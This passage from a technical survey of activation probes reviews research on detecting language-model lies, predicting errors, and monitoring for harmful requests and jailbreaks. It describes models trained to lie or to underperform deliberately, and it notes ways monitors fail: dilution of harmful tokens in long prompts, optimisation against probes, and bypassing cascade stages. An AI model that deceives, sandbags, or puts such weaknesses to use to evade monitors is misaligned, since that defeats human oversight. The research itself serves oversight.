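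Probes can also rely on the format of the examples. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. The paper warns that the probe may have learned the template used to elicit the lies, since every subject used the same one. Testing the probe on lies elicited in another way would show whether it relied on the template.

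Probes may also rely on writing style as a shortcut. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that probes with AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data collapsed when the style changed. Probes trained on varied styles averaged about 0.98, even on unseen styles. Varied training data can therefore remove a shortcut that researchers have thought of, but the failures on Liars' Bench suggest that preparing for an unfamiliar kind of lie is harder.

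Researchers disagree about whether role-play counts as deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, in which the model plays a guard who has to tell the president whether there has been a security breach. Gemini falsely reported that everything was secure, which MASK would label dishonest, but it also described the guard's posture and expression, as a novelist would. It may have been playing a character without trying to make anyone believe the statement.

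Smith and colleagues suggest checking whether the model drops the role when someone tells it to stop. Gemini almost always dropped the role after MASK prompts. But when the prompt told it that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it usually kept claiming to be Qwen. They conclude that the prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case the claim was not a lie. They based this experiment on the Convincing Game, the kind of test on which deception probes tend to score best.

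It is also hard to tell whether a model intends to deceive or has only learned a habit. Smith and colleagues compare a trained model to a dog that whines at the door because whining has often led to playtime in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it is probably acting from habit rather than trying to make the owner believe something. Researchers can similarly change what the user appears to know and check whether the model's behaviour changes. By this standard, the backdoored models may only have learned to respond to the year in the prompt.

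Even if a probe responds only to deception, the model may not use the direction it found. Bajwa and Poesio tested this by adding the probe's direction to the activations of an honest transcript and asking the model whether the assistant in it was deceptive. They measured the effect as

shift = (D with the direction added − D without it) ÷ (D for deceptive transcripts − D without it)

where D is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". A shift of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model judges the honest transcript as it would a deceptive one. On transcripts like the training data, adding twice the usual difference between the two classes gave a shift of 1.53 for a probe based on average activations but only 0.13 for a fitted linear classifier. The classifier was nevertheless the best detector across AI Liar and Roleplaying combined. On AI Liar, its direction even moved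 the model's judgement slightly the wrong way.

When the model wrote its own replies, adding the directions hardly changed how deceptive the replies were. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average rating never moved by more than 1.4 points on either test set.

### Models that contradict their own beliefs

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model trained to say the sky is green might still believe it is blue, but it might instead have come to believe it is green or learned to repeat the claim by reflex. The team surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to misbehave and found limited evidence that these models believed their supposed lies were false.

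Some labels in Liars' Bench may also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues used another language model to check the answers marked as correct in the multiple-choice Harm Pressure setting. Among Llama 3.3 70B's responses, this check contradicted 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on honest answers. The checking model can make mistakes too, but label errors on this scale would make any probe look worse than it is.

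To get better labels, the researchers trained 13 models that reason in writing before they answer. In one example, a model that has learned that the user is a woman uses feminine forms when translating her sentence into French. When she asks whether it knows her gender, it writes in its reasoning that it does, but denies it in its answer. The researchers discarded any responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They also gave some of the models unfamiliar tasks where the belief was relevant. The models trained on the user's gender acted on it in 60% or 78% of cases, depending on the base model, and those trained to do badly at maths reasoned about doing so in 94%.

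They then compared detectors on these models and on models that had only been prompted to lie. The table gives medians. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the Goldowsky-Dill design | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
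| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The first two detectors still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, each with an AUROC of 0.75. But the researchers had set the threshold on ordinary requests, and it was wrong for the trained models. With the Goldowsky-Dill design, the resulting alarms were hardly better than guesses. An operator could move the threshold, but would need labelled lies from the model to know where to put it.

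To find out whether the training or the type of lie caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to keep the user's gender secret. The Goldowsky-Dill design still performed at chance, so it does not seem to work on this type of lie. The "did you lie?" probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that the training caused its drop in performance.

A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours that language model, because the researchers had used the same kind of reasoning to verify what the trained models believed.

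When the lies came from prompts, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Detection was no harder on larger and newer models. Cooney and colleagues did not test whether this also holds for lies that models were trained to tell.

### Limits of prepared test models

If a probe fails on a model made to deceive, and the model really was deceptive, the probe is probably not a general deception detector. It is harder to generalize from a probe's success to other models. To prove that a model is lying, researchers need evidence of what it believes, and finding that evidence is itself a form of lie detection. Lies that no existing method can expose therefore never enter the test set. Labels based on the model's written reasoning have the same weakness. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers cannot use such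 labels to distinguish a detector of all deception from one that detects only deception the model puts into words.

Probe results may also depend on how a model acquired its behaviour. Cooney and colleagues trained their models on transcripts from a model that had been given written instructions to lie, so their results may still resemble those for prompted lying. Deception that emerged during ordinary training could produce different activations. A capable model might also recognise that it is being tested and lie more detectably than it would in normal use.

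Prepared tests also do not show how often a model deceives in normal use, because researchers decide how many lies to include. Without that rate, an operator cannot work out what share of alarms would be correct.

None of these experiments optimised a model against the probe. Such optimisation could weaken the signal without removing the behaviour. Using a probe's signal in training also changes the network the probe is supposed to measure, so the probe no longer fits Alain and Bengio's comparison to a non-invasive thermometer.

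## Predicting ordinary errors on new tasks and new models

Researchers can identify ordinary errors, such as a wrong capital or a wrong sum, by comparing the model's answer with the right one. They do not need evidence of what the model believes, as they would to label a reply deceptive. They can therefore collect thousands of errors that they did not deliberately induce, which makes it practical to test whether a probe still works on a different task or model.

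### How to build an error probe

An error probe is a linear probe that uses the activation at one token to predict whether a model's reply is right. To train it, researchers ask the model questions with known answers, let it reply in its own words, and label each reply right or wrong.

The labels apply only to the model that gave the replies. Another model will get different questions wrong, so its replies must be labeled separately.

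An error probe is worth building only if it beats signals that need no training. The simplest is the *output probability*. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", giving the first five words a probability of 0.99 each and "Hartford" a probability of 0.40. The minimum, 0.40, is a better warning than the average, 0.89, because it reflects the uncertainty about the word that matters. An operator can also ask the model whether its reply is true and record the probability it gives to "true".

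Another option is *agreement among repeated samples*. The operator asks the same question 30 times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and treats disagreement among the answers as a warning. This takes 30 times as much compute and misses mistakes that the model makes every time. For networks with early exits, disagreement between the exits is also a possible baseline.

### Which tokens carry the signal

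*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) compared probes with output probabilities and direct questioning on four models and ten datasets. The models, versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, are small and old by current standards. The table gives AUROCs for two of the models on trivia questions (TriviaQA), sentences where the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to (Winobias), and maths problems. The "answer tokens" are the part of the reply that makes it right or wrong, such as "Hartford".

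| Signal | Mistral: trivia | Mistral: pronouns | Mistral: maths | Llama: trivia | Llama: pronouns | Llama: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest output score in the whole reply | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Lowest output score in the answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Asking the model about its answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
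| Probe on the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe on the last answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Moving the probe from the end of the reply to the answer tokens raised its AUROC in every column, by up to 0.18. Earlier studies had usually probed the last token and so underestimated the signal. However, the monitor has to find the answer tokens first. Orgad and colleagues used a language model for this, which adds computation.

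The probe's advantage varies by task. On trivia questions with Llama, it beat the best output score by only 0.04, which might not justify training it. On Winobias, which tests pronoun resolution, the margin was more than 0.3, but that could partly reflect a shortcut. Some Winobias sentences fit gender stereotypes about jobs and others contradict them. If a model errs mainly on the sentences that contradict them, a probe could predict its errors by detecting whether a sentence fits the stereotype.

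The probe applied at the end of the question runs before the model has written anything, so it can only estimate whether the model tends to get such questions right. It gives the same score to right and wrong replies to the same question. It could still be useful for sending hard questions to a stronger model.

### From one task to another

Orgad and colleagues then trained probes on each dataset and tested them on the other nine. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but few of the transferred probes had a higher AUROC than the lowest output score in the answer tokens, which needs no training. The AUROCs above 0.5 therefore don't by themselves show that the probes found a general signal of error.

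Two choices in the experiment favoured the probes, which makes this result more convincing. The researchers chose the layer and token that worked best on the test dataset, which an operator facing a new task could not do. They also scored any probe with an AUROC below 0.5 as if its output had been reversed, so 0.3 became 0.7. An operator without labels would not know when to reverse the output.

Probes did transfer between some tasks that need similar skills. Those trained on one set of factual questions worked on others, and the same was true of common-sense reasoning. Orgad's team conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of error rather than a universal one. Some results don't fit this conclusion well. For example, probes transferred better from trivia to maths than from maths to trivia.

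Later studies mostly support the link to skills. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained probes on plain sums and tested them on sums within written reasoning. These probes reached about 85% accuracy, almost the same as probes trained on the reasoning itself. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), probes worked reasonably well on new datasets in the same domain, especially mathematics, but not consistently in other domains.

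*No Answer Needed* (2025) reports broader transfer. Its probe uses the model's activations on the question alone to predict whether the model will answer correctly. After training on TriviaQA, the probe did better than classifiers trained on a separate model's embeddings of the question text on every other dataset except GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. On TriviaQA, one of the text classifiers was slightly better. The activations therefore seem to contain information that transfers between kinds of question more easily than the wording does, but the probe still failed when the task changed from recalling facts to calculating.

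### When the probe prefers a better answer

The probe sometimes picks a correct answer that the model rarely gives. For each question, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers and used the probe to choose the one most likely to be correct. They compared this choice with the model's default answer, a randomly sampled answer and the most common answer.

Choosing answers with the probe raised accuracy on all three tasks tested. The gains were small where the model usually answered correctly anyway, but reached 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions. These included questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer and only occasionally the right one, so a majority vote would fail.

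The researchers interpret this as a mismatch between what a model encodes and what it writes. The experiment shows that the activations distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But the probe was trained on correct labels, so some of the information about what right answers look like may come from that training. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model internally favors the right answer but fails to output it.

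Repeated mistakes are also harder to recognise from a single reply. In a separate test, probes used only the activations from the default answer to predict which kind of error pattern a trivia question would produce over 30 samples. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions with many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Checking whether samples agree misses these repeated errors too, so combining the two signals would still leave some undetected.

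A probe can also detect a cause of errors without predicting the errors themselves. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested models on chains of arithmetic, some with corrupted information in the context. Probes detected the corruption almost perfectly but were not useful for predicting whether the final answer would be correct. The team had expected a signal lasting many steps to be a better warning than a brief peak, but it was not. The same pattern appeared across several model families, including reasoning models.

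Acting on the alarms was also risky, because prompting the model again made correct answers wrong about as often as it corrected wrong ones. A method called branch-and-pick corrected four answers on Llama 3.1 8B and made none wrong, but four cases are too few to show that it is safe.

### A robot under changed images

Outside text generation, errors can unfold over hundreds of steps, which makes early warning more valuable. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) studied OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. In a simulator, it completed 57 of 100 runs with normal images and 17 when a black rectangle covered part of the image.

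They recorded one activation per step and tried three signals:

- A *mean-difference probe* uses the difference between the average activations of failed and successful runs.
- A *logistic probe* learns to separate steps shortly before a failure from earlier steps and from successful runs.
- *Action disagreement* needs no activations. It measures how much the robot's chosen action varies when the image moves slightly.

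The AUROCs in the table measure how reliably each signal scored the last 15 steps before a failure above other steps in the failed runs. The probes in the last column were trained only on the black rectangle, while the test images shifted from side to side or up and down, as if the camera were shaking.

| Signal | Rectangle, layer 8 | Rectangle, layer 10 | Rectangle, layer 16 | Shaking camera, layer 16 |
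|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference probe | 0.666 | 0.585 | 0.654 | 0.635 |
| Logistic probe | 0.952 | 0.801 | 0.972 | 0.689 |

Action disagreement scored 0.496 with the rectangle, which is about chance. The logistic probe did much better, but lost most of its advantage when the images changed in a new way. A third change, to the colours, caused no failures in 100 runs, so those runs provided no test of detection.

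Even 0.972 is probably too high. The test runs repeated the tasks, starting positions and random seed of the training runs, so the probe may have been matching situations from its training data. Mahato and Ren therefore claim only that the activations separate the steps in hindsight. They also used automatic rules, such as 25 steps without enough progress, to set the time of failure, and nobody checked these times by hand.

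The results don't establish how early a useful warning would come. In further runs with the rectangle, the robot performed a dummy action whenever an alarm was active. The layer-16 logistic probe gave its warning 182 steps before failure, far outside the 15-step window it was meant to detect. It also raised about ten alarms per run, enough that one will often come early by chance. Its AUROC in these runs was 0.815, perhaps partly because the dummy actions made the runs less like the training runs.

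False alarms were also frequent on normal images. Mahato and Ren set the threshold so that 5% of steps in normal runs exceeded it, and required two such steps in a row for an alarm. The best probe still raised 3.32 alarms per run. Some may have been justified, since the robot often fails on normal images, but a supervisor would soon turn off a monitor that required stopping the robot three times per run.

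### Moving a probe to a successor model

Developers often replace a model with a successor trained from it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tests whether a probe trained on the original model still works on the successor. The probes detect harmful requests rather than errors, which is an easier task because the labels stay the same when the model changes.

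He started from four *base models*, trained only to continue text. Each has an *instruction-tuned* successor, trained to follow requests, and a *distilled* one, trained on reasoning written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. He trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests contain the same alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process. He then applied each probe unchanged to the successors. For comparison, he trained a new probe on each successor.

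| Base model | AUROC on the base | Change on the distilled model | New probe, distilled | Change on the instruction-tuned model | New probe, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 0.881 | −0.006 | 0.899 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 0.930 | +0.017 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 0.923 | +0.027 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 0.958 | +0.006 | 0.948 |

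The largest loss in AUROC was 0.011. Refitting would have raised AUROC by about 0.006 to 0.033, so the old probe did slightly worse than a refitted one even where its AUROC rose. The test used only 450 prompts, so somewhat larger losses remain possible. On about 2,000 prompts from another source, OR-Bench, the changes in AUROC ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

The result is surprising because the activations had moved. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35° between a base model and its successor. If the two classes are round clouds of equal size and rotation is the only change, a probe keeps a share cos θ of the distance between them. The AUROC is related to that distance d, measured in standard deviations, by

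AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a new probe would reach 0.90, so d is 1.81. A rotation of 30° leaves 87% of it, or 1.57, and the old probe's AUROC is about 0.87. A large rotation therefore causes only a modest loss. The probes on the distilled models did better still, keeping 88% to 98% of the distance, possibly because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probe's score. The angle was a poor guide to the change in AUROC.

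The false-alarm rate can change even when AUROC stays stable. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sounded harmful but were not. On the distilled models, the same probes and threshold flagged 38% to 68%. When the dataset changed instead, a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench.

Wording also accounts for part of the probes' performance. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, and by between 0.03 (for Llama 3.1 8B) and 0.20 on OR-Bench. For Llama 3.1 8B, an operator might do almost as well with a text classifier, which wouldn't depend on the model at all.

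### Anchors as shared coordinates

Reuse is harder when the new model isn't derived from the old one. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary safety probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The probes performed at chance even though the two models' activations have the same number of entries, because each model learned its own way of arranging information and the entries have no shared meaning.

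Their solution is to describe each activation by its angles to a fixed set of examples, called *anchors*. Both models process the same anchors. For an input x and anchors a₁ to aₙ, the probe receives

angle between h(x) and h(a₁), …, angle between h(x) and h(aₙ)

Suppose that in one model h(x) = (1, 0), h(a₁) = (1, 1) and h(a₂) = (0, 1). The angles from h(x) to h(a₁) and h(a₂) are 45° and 90°. Another model stores the same two features in the opposite order, so the vectors become (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0). A probe that reads the entries would fail on the second model, but the angles are still 45° and 90°.

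The method requires the models to place examples in similar positions relative to one another, even if their coordinates differ. Bakker and Louizos join the activations of all layers into one vector before calculating the angles, so they don't have to match layers between models. Setting up a new model requires running it on the anchors but doesn't require labels.

They used this to predict whether a model's solution to a maths problem would be correct, based on its average activations over the first 128 tokens. They trained the probes on 2,000 solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, with 300 of the training problems as anchors, and tested them on new MATH problems and on GSM8K. The AUROCs below are multiplied by 100, so chance is 50. For transfer between models, they chose the source probe that worked best on the other models for which they had labels.

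| Probe | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Standard probe, same model | 77.9 | 63.0 |
| Anchored probe, same model | 81.8 | 75.3 |
| Anchored probe from another model | 78.0 | 70.5 |

When only the problems changed, the standard probe lost 14.9 points and the anchored probe lost 6.5, even though both sets of problems test mathematics. When both the model and the problems changed, the anchored probe still did better than a standard probe tested on the model it was trained on. An anchored probe that used only one layer scored 81.6 on MATH, so the advantage there doesn't depend on combining layers.

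An AUROC of 75.3 is still far too low for a usable alarm. At a threshold that catches 90% of wrong GSM8K solutions, the anchored probe also flags 63.4% of correct ones, and the standard probe flags 81.7%. Such signals might help decide which solutions to retry, but they would be a poor basis for stopping a model.

Transfer also failed in some cases. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, anchored probes from other models scored 52.4 on MATH, barely above chance. A probe trained on GPT-OSS reached 78.7, so the model contained the signal, but arranged differently. Unlike the source models, GPT-OSS sends each token through only some of its components, but Bakker and Louizos couldn't isolate the cause of the failure. Trivia probes transferred successfully to the same model.

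How well a probe transfers also depends on the new model's ability. On multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 94.8 when applied to one with 70 billion, close to the 96.0 of a probe trained on the larger model itself. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was near chance. Developers might therefore be able to build a probe with less compute by training it on a small model, but a probe from a strong model probably won't work on a weak one.

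### When to refit

Smaller updates can also break a probe. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained safety probes on two open models, then kept the probes fixed while updating the models in 12 ways. Duan counted a loss of at least 0.05 in AUROC as a large drop.

Storing the model's weights with fewer bits, known as *quantisation*, caused large drops in 0.8% to 3.3% of the tests, depending on the method. Fine-tuning with small added weight matrices, known as *LoRA*, caused them in about 43%, and fine-tuning a quantised model this way caused them in 54%. Across all updates, large drops occurred in 57% of tests of probes for private information but only 8% of tests of probes for prompts from XSTest.

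The low figure for XSTest fits Tsatsos's results, which suggests that his probes kept working partly because of what they detect. But standard XSTest probes lost 5 to 10 points when Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen models to refuse harmful requests. Anchored probes that used several layers lost at most 4.2 points. In most tests on the larger model, anchored single-layer probes lost more than standard probes, so anchoring alone is not a reliable protection.

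In Duan's tests, the signal had usually moved but was still present, and newly trained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. The old probe can also be repaired without labels. The operator runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a matrix that maps the new activations onto the old ones, and applies it to the new activations before passing them to the old probe. This recovered at least half of the lost AUROC in all 111 cases that needed repair.

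A stale probe still produces plausible scores, so a user won't notice the problem by watching it run. The practical rule is to retest the probe after any fine-tuning, after a change of model and before using it on a new kind of task, and to spot-check it after quantisation. Much longer inputs also call for a retest, because they have caused probes for misuse to fail. Duan found that properties of the old probe and model can help predict which probes will fail, but recommends using them only to decide what to retest first.

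The retest should measure detection at the false positive rate the operator can tolerate. For harmful requests, Duan found that AUROC fell by a median of only 0.024, but the share caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of ten percentage points. Operators can reset the threshold with harmless examples alone, but a 0.1% false positive rate requires many thousands of them, since 1,000 would produce only one false alarm on average.

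To measure how many failures the probe catches, the operator needs labelled failures from the new model. For an error probe, the operator must run the new model on the test questions and mark its answers again. If the AUROC has not fallen but the alarm rate has changed, a new threshold may be enough. If the AUROC has fallen, the operator should try realignment or refit the probe, and compare the resulting probe with the new model's output probabilities before using it again.

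## Probes in deployed language models

Google has built probes into public versions of its language model Gemini, and Anthropic has run them on live traffic to Claude. These probes monitor the users more than the model, checking for requests for help with something dangerous, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer system. The evidence is usually in the text of the conversation, so a separate text classifier could do the same job. The main argument for a probe is that it needs far less compute.

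### Why a probe costs so little

To write a reply, a language model has to compute an activation for every token at every layer. A linear probe reuses these numbers and adds only one multiplication and one addition per entry. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, take the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 entries in each activation. A probe that reads every layer then needs

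2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

Only someone who already runs the monitored model and can read its activations gets the saving. The saving also doesn't account for the work of collecting training data and retesting the probe whenever the model changes.

### From token scores to one verdict

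A probe on a language model produces a score for every token, but the operator needs one verdict for the whole prompt or conversation. The simplest rule takes the *mean* of the scores. Suppose that harmless tokens score −2, harmful ones score 8, and the alarm goes off above 0. If 10 of a prompt's 40 tokens are harmful, the mean is 0.5 and the alarm goes off. If the same 10 tokens sit among 100,000, the mean is

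(10 × 8 + 99,990 × (−2)) ÷ 100,000 = −1.999

Without the harmful tokens, the mean would be −2. Lowering the threshold to −1.9995 would not help, because the means of ordinary prompts on different subjects are likely to differ by much more than 0.001.

Developers have tried several other rules:

- A *moving average* updates after each token, mₜ = α × sₜ + (1 − α) × mₜ₋₁, where sₜ is the token's score. The verdict is the highest value that m reaches. With α at 0.5, each new token counts for half.
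- A *rolling window* averages every run of, say, 10 consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average.
- An *attention* rule takes a weighted mean, with weights that the probe learns. If yⱼ is the activation of token j, possibly after some further processing, the score is Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ)(v · yⱼ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ). The vector q determines how much a token counts, and v determines its score.
- A *maximum* rule keeps only the highest-scoring token.

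The table shows the results of applying them to the example. We assume that the harmful tokens are consecutive and that the attention rule has learned to give a token with a score of 8 about 148 times the weight of an ordinary one.

| Rule | 10 harmful tokens among 40 | 10 harmful tokens among 100,000 | One harmless token that scores 8 by mistake, among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | −1.999 | −2.000 |
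| Attention | 7.8 | −1.85 | −1.99 |
| Moving average | 7.99 | 7.99 | 3 |
| Rolling window | 8 | 8 | −1 |
| Maximum | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The attention rule works on the short prompt, where the harmful tokens receive 98% of the weight. In the long prompt they receive only 1.5%, because so many ordinary tokens also receive weight. A probe trained on short prompts can therefore fail on long ones.

The maximum rule has the opposite problem. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, the chance of a false alarm rises from 0.1% for a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens to 63% for one of a million tokens. The rolling window dilutes isolated mistakes, but it also dilutes harmful passages much shorter than the window.

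Probes can combine layers as well as tokens. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, summarised the tokens within each layer of Llama 3.2 3B, then combined the layers using the same kind of rule. They tested the probes on ToxicChat, a set of real prompts labelled for toxicity, and measured the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most toxic prompts and most of its alarms are right. Fixed pooling (a mean or maximum) scored 73.5, a simple attention rule 80.5, and a larger attention network with 35 million parameters 84.5.

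When Meyoyan and Del Corro trained the probes on a different safety dataset, the scores on ToxicChat fell to 53.3, 64.8 and 72.9. The probes ranked in the same order, but each lost more than 11 points to the distribution shift. The largest probe still scored slightly higher than WildGuard (70.8), a separate safety classifier with 7 billion parameters.

### High-stakes conversations

Some conversations deserve a closer look even when nobody is misusing the model, such as when a user asks about chest pain. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that might lead to significant harm. The probes read layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

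The training data were entirely synthetic. GPT-4o generated high- and low-stakes situations and wrote prompts for them in different tones, lengths and languages. The researchers discarded ambiguous prompts. They also removed prompts that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by telltale words such as "minor", because the probe could have learned to rely on those words instead of the stakes.

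They then tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical records, mental health conversations and attempts to provoke harmful answers. People had written the text in five of the six. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, close to that of separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned for the task. The probes used about a million times less compute.

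The results were less impressive when the false positive rate was limited to 1% of low-stakes conversations. At that rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone in a system where false alarms directly affect users.

GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the probes may have learned what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes, though human annotators largely agreed with the labels on the samples they checked. The researchers again discarded ambiguous cases, so the test left out the conversations that are hardest to judge.

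Here the plain mean did almost as well as attention, while rules based on the last token or the maximum did worse overall. This is probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on its whole context, so the evidence is spread over many tokens. Single words could still cause the attention probe to make errors. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not the same question without the word "emergency".

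McKenzie and colleagues also built a cascade in which the probe scored every conversation and a language model scored the ones the probe was uncertain about. The final score for those uncertain conversations was the average of the probe's and the language model's scores. With a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the second stage, checking 40% of the conversations worked as well as running that model on all of them.

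The cascade sends "uncertain" conversations, those with probe scores close to the median, to the second stage. This suits test sets in which half the conversations are high-stakes. If only one in a thousand were high-stakes, the median would fall among the clearly harmless ones, and the cascade would send the wrong cases to the second stage. An operator would have to choose the uncertain range in some other way.

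Adding 32 labelled examples from the test domains improved the probes considerably. With more examples, they outperformed Llama 3.3 70B itself when the researchers simply asked it to judge the stakes. The researchers did not give the fine-tuned language models the same extra examples, so the experiment does not show that probes benefit more from them than fine-tuned models do.

### Anthropic's comparison of probes and classifiers

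Anthropic became interested in probes through its work on *Constitutional Classifiers*, separate language models that check conversations against written rules about dangerous content. They are meant to stop *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Running a classifier based on Claude 3.5 Haiku alongside the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of each conversation.

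In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for an alternative that needs less computation. They trained probes and separate classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Half were attempts to obtain information about building biological weapons, and half were harmless. The harmful test prompts included about 2,500 from people who had tried to break an earlier system.

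The methods were compared by their true positive rate, averaged over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counted as much as the range from 1% to 10%. An ordinary AUROC would have given most of the weight to false positive rates too high for practical use.

| Method | Cost (% of the main model) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | About 0.1 | Worse than the smallest separate classifier, which costs 0.6% |
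| Moving-average probe | About 0.1 | Between the classifiers that cost 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3 | Similar to the moving-average probe |
| Copy of the last layer, retrained as a classifier | About 4.25 | Similar to the classifier that costs 25% |

The compute estimates for the probes and the retrained layer are illustrative because Anthropic keeps its models' design confidential. The mean and moving-average probes had the same training, so the difference between them comes only from how they combined the token scores.

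The retrained layer is a branch off the main model, like an auxiliary classifier whose errors are not propagated to the layers below. Its loss on held-out synthetic data was much higher than that of a fully trained classifier with the same score on the test prompts. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest that building on the larger model improved generalisation to unfamiliar prompts. If so, a developer who compared classifiers by their loss on familiar data could choose one that does worse on unfamiliar prompts.

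They also tested cascades, with a cost of

cost of first stage + share of harmless prompts passed on × cost of second stage

If a probe uses 0.1% of the main model's compute and passes 5% of harmless prompts to a classifier that uses as much compute as the main model, the two together use 0.1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.1% of the main model's compute on those prompts. The best cascades reduced the compute needed for classification more than tenfold with little loss of performance.

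Some cascades did slightly better than the compute-intensive classifier alone. This can happen when the two stages make different mistakes, because the first removes harmless prompts that the second would have flagged. The benefit may not hold against an attacker, because anyone who finds a reliable way past the first stage also avoids the second.

The study shows that probes can recognise existing attacks, but it did not test how well they withstand attacks aimed at them. The attackers had targeted other classifiers on Claude 3.5 models and knew nothing about the probes, which monitored a Claude 3 Sonnet model.

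### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran this harder test on probes in January 2026. Their system monitors a reply while the model is generating it, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with harmless text, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that text as harmless.

They changed the training in two ways. First, they averaged the probe's score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one stray token could not dominate. Second, they weighted the loss at each position t by

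wₜ = exp(zₜ / τ) ÷ Σₛ exp(zₛ / τ)

where zₜ is the averaged score and τ is a constant, set to 1. Positions that look harmful to the probe therefore count most.

If a probe scores the three positions in a short exchange −2, −2 and 3, the last position receives about 99% of the weight. When the label is "harmful", the weighted loss is 0.08, compared with 1.43 for an ordinary average, so the probe is barely penalized for scoring the beginning as harmless. When the label is "harmless", the weighted loss is 3.01, compared with 1.10. The weighted loss therefore penalizes a confident false alarm heavily, which is appropriate in a system where a single alarm can stop the reply.

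On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack attempts, the resulting probe did almost as well as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The probe's score combined activations from all layers, and using fewer layers worsened the results. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

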